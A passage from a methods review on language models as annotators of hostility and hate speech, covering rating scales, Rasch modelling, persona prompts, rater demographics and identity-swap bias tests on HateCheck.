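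Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three rating ranges to find the one on which models and people agree best. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on all three ranges and could give fractions. The items came from six collections, which covered tasks such as judging toxicity, moral choices and the quality of summaries. The researchers compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation, which is lower when two sets of scores differ in level or in order.

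| Range | Agreement between people and models | Reliability, six male students | Reliability, six female students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.932 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over the 0–100 scale is small for a study with 12 people and 150 items. The lower agreement on the 0–10 scale may be due more to the people than to the models. On that scale, the men agreed with one another less than on the other two, while the models agreed with one another slightly more. A few men who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused much of the drop.

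The best range also depended on the task. For toxicity, 0–5 was best by about three points, but 0–100 was best for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, and 0–10 was best for rating chatbot answers. The study did not include scales that run from negative to positive, so it is little help in choosing a scale for warmth. For hostility, 0–5 is a reasonable starting point.

### Seven labels or three on W&C-Sent

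Ayesh and colleagues also asked their models to sort the W&C-Sent posts into three categories: low, neutral and high. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy on trust was 0.86, twice its 0.43 with seven labels. Part of the gain comes from having fewer categories, which makes it easier to be right by chance. The first column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common category, calculated from its share of the whole collection.

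| | Commonest category | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Fine-tuned BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Sociability | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Competence | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

For trust, GPT-4o closes 67% of the gap between always answering "low" and a perfect score, but with seven labels it closes 27% of the equivalent gap. Most of its seven-label errors are therefore about degree, and it usually gets the direction right.

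With three labels instead of seven, GPT-5.2's accuracy on sociability rose from 0.31 to 0.83, but on competence it reached only 0.49, which is no better than always answering "low", within the margin of error. Its seven-label competence scores were within one point of the human label 73% of the time, but a near match can still fall in the wrong category. If people rate a post +1 and the model answers 0, the model has chosen "neutral" instead of "high". A model that answered "neutral" whenever a post gave little evidence of competence would often make this error.

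BERTweet had the highest accuracy on competence, but its macro-F1, which weights the three categories equally, was only 0.50, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o. This may be because BERTweet rarely recognises neutral posts. That would barely lower its accuracy here, where only a tenth of the posts are neutral, but it would do badly on a collection in which most posts say nothing about competence.

These results also depend on how the researchers combined several people's ratings into one category. Ayesh and colleagues describe two rules. One uses cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5 and treats everything between them as neutral. The other takes the majority among negative, zero and positive ratings, and treats a tie between negative and positive as neutral. Suppose five people rate a post −1, −1, −1, +1 and +2. The average is 0, so applying the cut-offs to the average makes the post neutral, but the majority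 vote makes it low.

The published category shares do not fit the cut-offs because, according to an appendix, they come from a majority vote. Only 9.9% of the competence labels are neutral, but the cut-offs should make roughly a quarter of the posts neutral. They count an average between −0.5 and 0.5 as neutral, and the same averages round to 0 when there are seven labels. The paper describes neutral as the most frequent of the seven labels, particularly for competence, and always guessing the most common competence label was right 24% of the time. The paper gives the cut-offs where it reports agreement between individual raters. Their ratings are whole numbers, so there the cut-offs only separate negative, zero and positive ratings.

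The choice of rule changes what "neutral" means. The 251 evenly split cases mentioned earlier make up most of the 352 neutral labels across the three dimensions, so "neutral" in this version usually means that the raters disagreed. Both rules were tried with the paper's fine-tuned classifier. If the language models' test labels came from averages and cut-offs, the most common competence category would probably be smaller than 47%, which would make GPT-5.2's score of 0.49 slightly better than it looks.

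Three categories are enough to find out whether posts are mostly favourable, but they would hide a shift from mild to extreme distrust. A researcher who is unsure can label posts with seven categories and merge them later, since three categories can't be split into seven afterwards. The rule for merging should be in the codebook before labelling starts.

### Replacing one rating with ten questions

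An overall rating leaves the annotator to decide how much an insult counts compared with a threat. Kennedy and colleagues' Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses ten narrower questions, called items. They cover a comment's sentiment and respect towards a group, whether it insults, humiliates or dehumanises the group, whether it presents the group as inferior, whether it attacks or defends the group, whether it calls for violence or mass killing, and whether it is hate speech. The hate speech item has three possible answers, and the others have five.

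The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 American online workers. The researchers oversampled comments likely to be hateful or supportive, so the raw totals do not show how common hate speech is on these sites. Each worker labelled 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, so the researchers could compare how strict two workers were even if their ordinary comments were different.

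Simply adding up the ten answers would ignore these differences in strictness, and would treat agreement that a comment is insulting as equal to agreement that it calls for genocide. Kennedy and colleagues instead used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the comment, the item and the rater:

log(pₙᵢⱼₖ / pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pₙᵢⱼₖ | The probability that rater j gives comment n answer k on item i |
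| pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ | The probability of the answer one step lower, where higher answers are more hateful |
| θₙ | The hatefulness of comment n |
| δᵢ | The difficulty of item i, or how hateful a comment must be before raters give it high answers |
| αⱼ | The severity of rater j, or how much it takes before this rater gives high answers |
| τₖ | The threshold for step k, or how hard it is to move from answer k − 1 to answer k |

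The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.5, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between "neither" and "agree" is 0.2. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.8, so "agree" is e^0.8 = 2.2 times as likely as "neither". For a rater with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.2, so "agree" is only 0.8 times as likely. A more severe rater in this model is therefore less likely to condemn a comment, which is the opposite of what "severe" usually suggests.

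In this model, two careful people can answer differently because they have different thresholds for calling something hateful. Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters do not have to agree as long as each is consistent. The model estimates how strict each rater is and adjusts the comments' scores accordingly. But it cannot remove a bias that all the raters share, and the basic version assumes that a rater is equally strict on every item and towards every group.

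### How models answer the ten questions

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the ten items to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. To compare the models' severity with people's, they used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and fixed the hatefulness scores and item difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings.

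All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to label a comment as hateful. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose severity is 0, GPT-5.4 had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, and Llama had about 3.6 times the odds. In a larger test of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

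Correcting each model's overall severity would not make its ratings match people's, because the gap between models and people varied by item. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They seem to have interpreted those items more literally than people did. In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and 11% of models considered it genocidal.

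The models' answers to some items also did not form a proper scale. The thresholds τₖ should rise from each step to the next, so that "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree" does. If two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. When the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the nine models' answers on 5,990 comments, the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no consistent order. These items may suit a yes-or-no answer better, since a comment either calls for mass killing or does not. People had trouble with the same items, and the version of the scale based on human ratings reduces each of them to two answers.

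Agreement statistics can miss this problem. If every model jumps from "strongly disagree" to "agree" on the same comments, the models will agree closely even though the answers in between serve no purpose. On the 70 reference comments, Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanisation, both higher than among people, but only 0.55 for genocide. Merging neighbouring answers until the steps are in order fixes the problem.

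### The order of the questions

When one prompt contains several questions, the model's early answers can influence its later ones. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with a set of questions that normally starts with sentiment and builds up to genocide. In the reversed version, genocide came first and sentiment came near the end. Most models rated the text as less hateful in this version, which counts as greater severity. The change was statistically significant only for the four models that scored lowest on the capability index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5.

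For these four models, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were 1.31 to 1.84 times as large in the original order as in the reversed one. If a model was equally likely to choose either answer in the original order, its probability of choosing the higher one in the reversed order would be 43% with a factor of 1.31 and 35% with a factor of 1.84, the figure for GPT-OSS 120B.

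A model that has just answered "no" to the questions about genocide and violence may be less likely to call the comment insulting, but the experiment does not test this explanation. The original prompt also includes an example of dehumanisation that the reversed prompt omits. This could affect the dehumanisation item, but it is unlikely to explain a shift across all ten items.

Asking each question in a separate call removes the influence of earlier answers, but takes ten calls per comment instead of one. In the researchers' test, the models' ranking by severity stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two methods, but individual models could still change considerably. MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which nearly doubles its odds of choosing the higher answer. Running the full set of questions in two orders on a pilot sample takes fewer calls and can show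 whether the scores change.

### Comparing two texts instead of rating one

A researcher can avoid numerical scales altogether by showing the model two posts and asking which one expresses more distrust of its target. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a score z for each post. The probability that the model picks post i over post j is

P(i over j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

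If post i scores one point higher than post j, the model should pick post i 73% of the time. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), an earlier test of prompts for rating emotional intensity, also included best–worst scaling, in which the model picks the most and least intense of several texts.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier research in which comparisons were more stable than direct ratings and closer to human judgement. Licht and colleagues found the same advantage over simply asking for a number, but direct ratings worked as well as comparisons or better when they averaged all the points on the scale, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking its single likeliest answer. In the earlier example, the mayor post had a 60% chance of −2 for trust and a 40% chance of −3, so the likeliest answer is −2 but the weighted average is −2.4. Averaging spreads out scores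 that would otherwise cluster on a few numbers.

The table shows how well one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, ranked texts when the prompt included five labelled examples. The figures are rank correlations with human scores.

| Quality measured | Comparisons | Weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fear about immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 |

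The human scores came from pairwise comparisons, which should, if anything, have favoured the comparison method. But weighted ratings require access to the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of them. If a model answers without reasoning first, averaging its ratings over many runs at a temperature of 1 approximates the weighted rating but costs more.

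Comparing every pair of texts takes many model calls, because n texts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 1,633 items in W&C-Sent would require about 1.33 million comparisons for each dimension, compared with 1,633 direct ratings. Researchers usually compare only a sample of pairs. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons for 1,271 arguments, or about 11 per argument. At that rate, W&C-Sent would need about 18,000 comparisons per dimension, and twice as many calls if the model sees each pair in both orders.

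Showing each pair of texts in both orders is worthwhile because swapping them can reverse the model's choice. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), inconsistent choices are most common among closely matched pairs, where people also tend to disagree. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a related problem in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Earlier research found that this too is more common when the items are close in quality. A model can also contradict its own ratings, for example by rating A above B but picking B in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a measure of these conflicts, which a researcher could calculate on a small sample.

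Scores from comparisons also have no natural zero, which is a drawback when measuring warmth and hostility. They can show that one post is colder than another, but not whether either is cold. If every post in a collection became equally more hostile, the scores would stay the same. A researcher can add a reference point by including posts that people have already rated as neutral and measuring how far the other posts' scores are from theirs.

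## Whose perception the labels represent

When researchers average several people's ratings of a post, they treat disagreement as noise. But if people of different backgrounds tend to see different amounts of hostility, the average also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 30% of younger adults and 60% of older ones consider a joke about immigrants hateful. On a large panel with 65% younger raters, about 41% would mark it as hateful, so the majority label would be "not hateful". With 30% younger raters, 51% would mark it as hateful, and the majority label would be "hateful". Neither panel is mistaken, so researchers decide whose view to measure when they choose a panel.

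### Differences between human raters

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, looked for such differences in the public release of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 135,556 labels from 8,472 American online workers. They used the workers' answers to one question, whether a post contains hate (yes, no or maybe). For each pairing of a rater trait with a target trait, such as older raters and gay targets, they compared the labels of raters with the trait to other raters' labels for the same posts. Two measures describe the result:

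intensity I = (H − L) / (H + L)

prevalence P = (H + L) / N

N is the number of comparisons. H is the number in which the rater with the trait gave the more hateful label, and L is the number in which that rater gave the less hateful one. If the labels match in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the rater with the trait gives the more hateful label in 16 and the less hateful one in 4, then P is 0.20 and I is 0.60. Multiplying P by I gives the net difference, 12% of comparisons. High intensity alone can mean little, because two groups that differ in only one comparison out of 100 have an intensity of 1 or −1.

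The differences were statistically significant for 900 of 1,950 pairings. Teenagers and young adults generally marked less hate than middle-aged and older people. Giorgi and colleagues suggest this is because younger people are more used to harsh language online. But some earlier studies they cite found the opposite, so the pattern may not hold for other samples.

Differences between raters also depended on whom the text targeted. Transgender women marked more hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people than other raters did, while atheists marked less hate against people with impaired sight or hearing. Raters who shared a trait with the target differed significantly from other raters for 16 of the 29 traits that the two could share. They marked more hate for ten of these traits and less for six.

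The study examines one rater trait at a time, so a difference by age could partly reflect religion or education. It also counts every pair of labels on a post, which gives great weight to a small set of posts with many raters. A post with 200 raters can contribute thousands of comparisons, while an ordinary post contributes only a few.

### How much background explains

A person's background is a poor predictor of how they will label a particular text. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections in which many people had judged the same texts. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

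Differences this small can still matter for averages. Suppose 35% of one group and 45% of an equally large group consider a text offensive. The variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so group membership explains only about 1% of the variation, even though the averages differ by ten percentage points. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of individual differences but doesn't remove the difference between the groups.

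### Whose view a model gives by default

A model that isn't told whose view to take may still match some groups' ratings better than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and 12 were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness, all on five-point scales.

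The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave the five answers with the spread of answers in each group of raters. One comment about abortion laws shows why they did not simply compare averages. Two men rated its offensiveness 2 and two rated it 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both averages are 2.5, but the women were much more divided. The similarity score s accounts for this:

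s = 1 − (average distance that ratings must move to turn one spread into the other) / 4

For these men and women, the ratings must move one point on average, so s is 0.75. A perfect match scores 1.

On average across the three tasks, every instruction-tuned model was closer to White raters than to Black raters, with a mean gap in s of 0.047. On offensiveness alone, the gap was 0.023, and three of the 12 models were closer to Black raters. Gender made almost no difference. The gap sizes are uncertain because groups with more raters per text have smoother spreads of ratings, which are easier to match. When the researchers corrected for this, the racial gap shrank but remained in every instruction-tuned model, while most of the gap in base models disappeared.

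Some models' offensiveness ratings may be closer to those of younger people. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that, for both GPT-4o and Claude, the distance between the model's offensiveness rating and a person's grew by about 0.01 points per year of the person's age, or 0.4 points over 40 years. It found no such effect for politeness.

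Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four collections for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three wordings of each prompt. They then tested which factors predicted whether a model's label matched an individual rater's.

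Raters' gender, race and education made little difference to how well the models matched their labels. On a scale where 0.5 means that a model matches two groups equally well, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The models matched White raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-White raters more often on one of the toxicity collections. By far the strongest predictor of a match was how much people disagreed about the text.

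That last result is partly arithmetic. When people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, no label can match more than half of them, so human disagreement would predict how often people agree with a model even if the model consistently favoured one group.

### Does equal agreement rule out harm?

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the models' labels "without substantial representational harms". Their results support only the narrower claim that these models did not match one broad group of raters much more often than another. Even a gap of five percentage points can matter. It would arise if two groups held opposite views on 5% of the texts and the model's labels matched the same group's views every time, and those could be the texts a study is about.

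The study combines all non-White raters, which can also hide differences among them. In Occhipinti and colleagues' version of the same politeness data, Black raters scored emails 0.028 above the overall average and Asian raters 0.027 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the two groups would largely cancel these differences.

More importantly, overall agreement with raters can hide errors that fall on one target, as earlier examples showed. If two groups of raters read every post the same way, a model that misses hostility towards immigrants matches both groups equally often, so Brown and colleagues' measure would show no problem. Detecting such errors requires the tests of target bias in the next section.

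### What a changed label can mean

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with a stated identity. If the label changes, the new label may be closer to how members of that group read the text. It may instead reflect a caricature, which exaggerates a real difference or invents one. The change may also be noise, in which case another small edit or a second run of the same prompt would also have changed the label.

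Counting changed labels cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of personas, such as "Muslim" and "not Muslim", in four older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Between 1.7% and 12.4% of labels differed within a pair. The researchers interpret the differences as annotator bias and discuss how each persona's background shaped its judgement. But they did not measure how often labels changed between identical runs, or compare the personas with real members of the groups. Rewording a definition changed a similar or larger share of labels in Mamaev and colleagues' experiment.

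*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) applied a similar test to 17 models and 5,000 Bangla comments. The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86%, when Qwen 2.5 7B's persona switched between "female" and "not female", to 31.45%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". The study counts any change as bias, so a model that ignored its persona would get a perfect score. Qwen's labels were stable but not accurate, with an F1 score of only 0.41 for the female persona. Some of the six labels had similar meanings, such as "offensive" and "harmful", which probably made changes more likely.

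*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model detects hate better when given a persona from the targeted group. The test used 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups and compared the model's answers with labels from online workers. The table shows F1 scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash with one-line personas.

| Target | Persona from the target group | Persona from another group | No persona |
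|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Mexicans | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| Muslims | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
| Jews | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| Women | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

Personas from the target group always did better than those from the other group, although several of the differences are too small to mean much with about 200 statements per target. Using no persona worked best for every target. The paper's text places the results without a persona between the other two, but its own figures for these short personas contradict this. Gemini missed more hate with either kind of persona. For statements about women, it missed 46% of the hateful ones without a persona, 60% with a woman's persona and 69% with a man's.

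Longer personas, which the model wrote after searching Wikipedia, raised Gemini's scores for most targets. They also made the advantage of sharing the target's identity less consistent: the other group's persona did better in four of 12 comparisons across Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini. These personas can be caricatures by design. For a post arguing that only people born in the United States should live in the country, the system created Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout small-town Catholic who wants stricter border controls. Her opinion on border controls came from the model, not from Catholics. Because the personas were scored against the labels of online workers in general, even a higher score would not show that a persona represents its group.

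### Comparing personas with real members

To tell the three explanations apart, a researcher needs the model's labels with and without the persona, and labels for the same texts from members of the group and from other people. If the persona represents the group, adding it should change the model's ratings on the texts where members differ from others, in the same direction and by the same amount. If the persona is a caricature, the ratings should shift consistently, but not in the way that members' labels differ from other people's. If the change is noise, running the same prompt twice should change about as many labels as adding the persona.

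For every human label in their data, Giorgi and colleagues gave a small model, Solar, that rater's profile as a persona and had it label the same post. Only 65 of the 1,950 pairings of persona and target showed a significant difference, compared with 900 for people, so the personas mostly had little effect. In the 36 pairings where both people and personas showed a difference, the correlation between their intensities was −0.1. The personas therefore did not reproduce the direction or strength of the human differences. Three other small models did no better, but larger and newer ones might.

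Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a persona helped base models match every group slightly better but made instruction-tuned models match some groups worse. On offensiveness, the Black persona lowered the similarity score with real Black raters by 0.074. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, and a second prompt format had a similar effect.

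Part of the change came from an increase in ratings that many personas shared. The models' default politeness ratings were too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so personas that raised the ratings improved the match even when they did not reflect the group's view. Comparing personas with each other removes this shared increase. The table makes this comparison for instruction-tuned models, using the published averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are rough because the groups rated partly different texts.

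| Difference in average rating | Real raters | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
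| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

On offensiveness, the personas exaggerate the difference between Black and White raters and show a difference between women and men that the human raters don't. Elsewhere, two differences are close to those among human raters and two go in the wrong direction. A researcher could not have known which personas to trust without the human ratings.

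Adding more details to a persona does not reliably improve a model's agreement with people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five small open models. For toxicity, four models agreed best with people when the prompt gave one to three traits, and including all eight was never best. For offensiveness, most models did best with no persona. The gains from personas may be overstated, because they come from picking the best of up to 255 combinations.

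Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer the most favourable evidence. Giving models a rater's profile barely improved predictions of that person's label, but it improved predictions of group and population averages. One reason is that models without a profile predicted too much consensus. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended, when this was true of only 17% of the texts. Profiles made these predictions less extreme, which helps even if the model has learned little about any particular group. When the models also reasoned about how the person's background might matter, they captured some general tendencies of groups. But they were barely better than chance at identifying which texts a group would find unusually offensive or inoffensive.

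### Choosing whose view to ask for

These studies measured qualities such as offensiveness, hate and politeness, not the warmth or competence attributed to a target. Raters' backgrounds may matter less when raters report what a writer expresses than when they say how offensive they find the text, but researchers would need to test this.

If a study concerns how a broad audience sees a text, the prompt can ask for an average reader's view, as long as the researcher specifies the population and checks the labels against a panel that resembles it. Simulating many personas may be unnecessary. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' data, models that directly estimated the share of people who would find a text offensive had a mean squared error of 0.065, without any profile or extra training. The lowest error from predicting individual answers and averaging them was 0.075.

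If the study concerns a particular group, its members should supply the human labels. A persona prompt is defensible only after the researcher has compared the labels it produces with members' ratings of similar texts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 35% and 45%, the comparison needs about 380 independent labels from each group, and more if each person labels many texts.

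If the disagreement itself matters, the researcher should keep every label along with basic information about the rater, so that others can reweight the panel to represent a different population. The researcher should also ask the model for a spread of answers instead of a single score. Correcting for each rater's severity, as Kennedy and colleagues do, would remove some of the differences that such a study is meant to measure, so the uncorrected labels are worth keeping too.

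## Testing whether the label depends on who the target is

A model can agree equally well with raters of every background and still apply a different standard to posts about women than to posts about Muslims. That would violate measurement invariance, the requirement that a measure apply the same standard to every group. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is inaccurate but invariant, so comparisons between people still come out right. If it added two kilograms only to tall people, it would not be invariant, and it would distort any comparison between tall and short people.

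In text annotation, the groups to compare are usually the targets. A hostility label is invariant if two posts that express the same hostility get the same label, whoever they are about.

### Why accuracy cannot show invariance

A model can be accurate overall and still make large errors for one target, as the earlier example of posts about women showed. Calculating accuracy separately for each group would reveal such errors but not their cause. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured how well eight open models separated hateful from non-hateful texts about ten groups. It used AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful text above a random non-hateful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.57 for texts about women and 0.69 for texts about LGBTQ people, and every model did worst on texts about either women or Black people. The models may share a bias, or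 the texts about those two groups may have been harder to classify, for example because they contained more sarcasm.

### The identity-swap test

An identity swap separates these explanations by keeping the sentence and changing only the group it names.

1. The researcher writes templates with a gap for the target, such as "I can't stand [group]". Each template needs a correct label that holds for every group.
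2. The researcher fills each template with every group, changing only the grammar where necessary.
3. The model labels every version in a separate call, with the same prompt and settings.
4. For each group and template, the researcher subtracts the average error for the other groups on that template.
5. The average of these differences over all templates is the group's excess error.

As a formula, the excess error of group g is

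Δ(g) = (1/N) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/(G − 1)) Σₕ e(t, h) ]

N is the number of templates and G is the number of groups. The error e(t, g) is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers every group h except g. The calculation is done separately for hateful templates, where an error is a missed hateful statement, and for non-hateful templates, where an error is a false alarm.

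In this invented example, a model labels five hateful templates for four groups, and 1 marks a miss.

| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants | Black people | Women minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misspelt insult | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1, so the excess for women is 1/5, or 20 percentage points. This equals the difference between the miss rate for women (40%) and the average for the other groups (20%). For each of the other groups, the excess is −6.7 points.

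The four figures always add up to zero with this formula, so a negative excess for Muslims doesn't mean that the model labels statements about them as hateful too readily. Missing more statements about women would also produce it. A model that missed every statement would have no excess for any group, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

### Missed hate about women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran this test with HateCheck, a set of English test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It has 421 templates that appear in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Four models labelled the sentences in September 2026 at temperature 0. The prompt asked for "hateful" or "non-hateful", a confidence score and a brief reason, but did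 not define hate speech.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences that the model flagged and the share of non-hateful sentences that it did not flag. It is calculated over all 3,728 HateCheck sentences, including some that exist only for certain groups. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) | Hateful templates whose label changed with the group |
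|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap for women, while DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap. A researcher who chose the most accurate model would therefore have missed noticeably more hate about women. Even Hy4's gap barely affects its accuracy. Removing the gap would raise the share of hateful statements that Hy4 finds by about 1.2 points (8.3 / 7) and its balanced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

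Hy4 missed roughly 10% of the hateful statements about women (32 statements), compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. Eight of the 32 expressed strong dislike, such as "I really can't stand women like you", and nine used altered spelling. Hy4 tended to make the same error on a statement and on its misspelt version, with a correlation of 0.55, so the 32 misses are not all independent. The confidence intervals treat templates as independent and are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

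Wang and Song report that the original HateCheck study found the same weakness in fine-tuned BERT models, which made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. But all four models in the new test come from Chinese companies, and one showed almost no gap, so the result may not apply to other models.

### The models' explanations

Wang and Song also compared the reasons a model gave for its labels on different versions of a template. When the model missed a statement, a program searched its reason for phrases that deny that the statement targets a group or that treat it as personal. When the model labelled a version correctly, the program searched its reason for references to a protected group. A template counted as a contrast if the program found both.

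Hy4 described the "women like you" statement as dislike of a specific individual, but when the same sentence named trans people, it described the statement as aversion to them as a group. Of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but labelled correctly for other groups, 22 showed this contrast. So did nine of 16 for DeepSeek, four of six for GLM and neither of two for MiniMax.

Wang and Song interpret this as a shift in the concept that the models apply, but there are three reasons for caution. An explanation normally has to fit its label, so a model that has answered "non-hateful" will tend to deny that a group is under attack, whatever caused the answer. The contrast also appeared in nine of the 15 templates that Hy4 missed for immigrants, so it is not specific to women. Finally, the prompt listed the label before the explanation, so the model wrote its explanation after choosing the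 label, unless it had reasoned beforehand.

The models' other answers also conflict with the explanation that they exclude attacks on individuals. GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful, calling it exaggerated frustration with an individual, but labelled the same threat against "that trans person" hateful. All four models also labelled "She should be killed" and "You are human garbage" hateful, although both attack individuals, neither names a group, and HateCheck counts both as non-hateful. The explanations are useful for finding inconsistencies, but they do not establish what caused them.

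### Adding a definition

The gap might have arisen because the prompt did not define hate speech, so Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

| Excess misses (points) | Without definition | With definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
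| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 | about −0.1 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The definition did not close the gap for women. Most of the gap clearly remained for Hy4. The result for DeepSeek is less certain, because the confidence interval includes both no change and the near disappearance of the gap.

Hy4 did worse on statements about immigrants when given the definition, missing 13 that it had previously caught. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason. HateCheck counts immigrants as a protected group, so its labels do not quite match its definition, and Hy4 arguably followed the definition as written. Before adding a list of protected groups to a codebook, a researcher should check that the list includes every target in the study.

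### False alarms and reclaimed slurs

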